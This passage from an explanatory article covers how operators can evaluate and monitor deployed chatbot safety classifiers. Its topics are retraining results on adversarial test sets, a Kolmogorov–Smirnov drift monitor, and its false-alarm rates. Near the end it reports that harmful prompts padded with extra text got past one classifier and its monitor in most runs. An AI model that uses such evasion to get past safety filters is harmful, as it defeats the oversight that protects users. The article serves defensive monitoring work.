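| BBFI Standard, from crowdworkers | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| BBFI Adversarial, from crowdworkers | 86.2% | 78.7% |

F1 on the adversarial set, one of the four older datasets, fell by 7.5 points, even though that set was still in the training data. Xu and colleagues conclude that performance on the older datasets was unaffected, but this is true only of the other three. An operator that retrains a classifier should therefore keep its old tests of deliberate attacks and check each score separately, because the average over the four older tests would have fallen by less than 2 points.

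The 47-point gain on public conversations makes the original classifier look worse than it was. As Xu and colleagues point out, that classifier had already screened the chatbot's replies, so any unsafe replies left in the data were ones it had missed. Its F1 was above zero, so the test must also have included violations it could detect, perhaps in users' messages, 10.3% of which the crowdworkers judged inappropriate. Any operator that tests a filter on messages the filter has let through will have this problem. The operator can avoid it by storing the blocked messages and labelling a sample of those too.

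User complaints were a poor substitute for these labels. BlenderBot's users marked about one reply in 1,000 as inappropriate, but the crowdworkers judged 46% of the marked replies to be good.

### Noticing a shift without labels

An operator usually has the classifier's scores for every message and correct labels for very few. A monitor can compare recent scores with those from a period when the classifier was known to work. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Jun Wen Leong tested one based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

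*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_recent(*x*) − *F*_reference(*x*)|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of recent scores are at or below 0.2, *D* is at least 0.35. The monitor recalculates *D* after each message, using the latest 100 or 200 scores, and raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold. The reference stays fixed because, if it were continually updated, a slow shift could become part of it and go unnoticed.

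Leong used 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift to set the alarm threshold so that *D* exceeded it in only about 3% of them. The test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attacks on chatbots. Leong ran 800 tests across four classifiers and five kinds of shift, and counted a test as a detection if the alarm went off after the change and did not go off in a matching stream with no change.

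By that standard, the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts. With a window of 100 scores, it took an average of 40 messages to detect a shift. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 tests, but failed 106 of them because it raised one before the change or in the matching stream. Depending on the classifier, it raised a false alarm in 2.0% to 9.5% of the streams with no change. A bank with 10,000 messages a day has 20 stretches of 500, so it could expect a false alarm every two or three days at the lower rate and about two a day at the higher one.

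These shifts were easy to detect because nearly all the traffic changed at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some messages changed, the same monitor detected the shift 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the messages had changed.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong combined general requests, code, creative writing and longer conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold using this mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Live traffic could be harder still, because Leong had first removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts.

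A change in scores doesn't prove that the classifier has become less accurate, and Leong did not measure accuracy in these tests. The table shows how two very different changes can have the same effect on the share of messages flagged.

| Situation | Violations in traffic | Recall | False-positive rate | Messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 2.4% | 18% |
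| New wording confuses the classifier | 0.5% | 90% | 6% | 6.4% | 7% |
| More customers break the rule | 5% | 90% | 2% | 6.4% | 70% |

In the last row, the classifier is as good as it was before. The monitor might also miss both changes, because the share of scores above the cut-off rises by only 4 percentage points. If the other scores stay where they were, *D* is 0.04, below the alarm threshold of 0.29 in one of Leong's tests. Counting flags over a longer period would be more sensitive here. In 1,000 messages, the operator would expect about 24 flags before either change and 64 after it.

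Accuracy can also fall sharply while the scores hardly change. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with added text that made one classifier score them as safe. The monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of their scores looked like those of harmless messages. Such a monitor also can't detect a change of policy, because an unchanged classifier gives the same messages the same scores under the new rule.

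After an alarm, a few labels can narrow down the cause. If an operator in the situation above labelled 50 flagged messages, it would find about 35 violations if more customers were breaking the rule, but only three or four if new wording had caused false flags. Checking flagged messages doesn't reveal violations that the classifier has missed. To find those, the operator also has to label messages below the cut-off, starting with the ones just under it, where missed violations are often most common.
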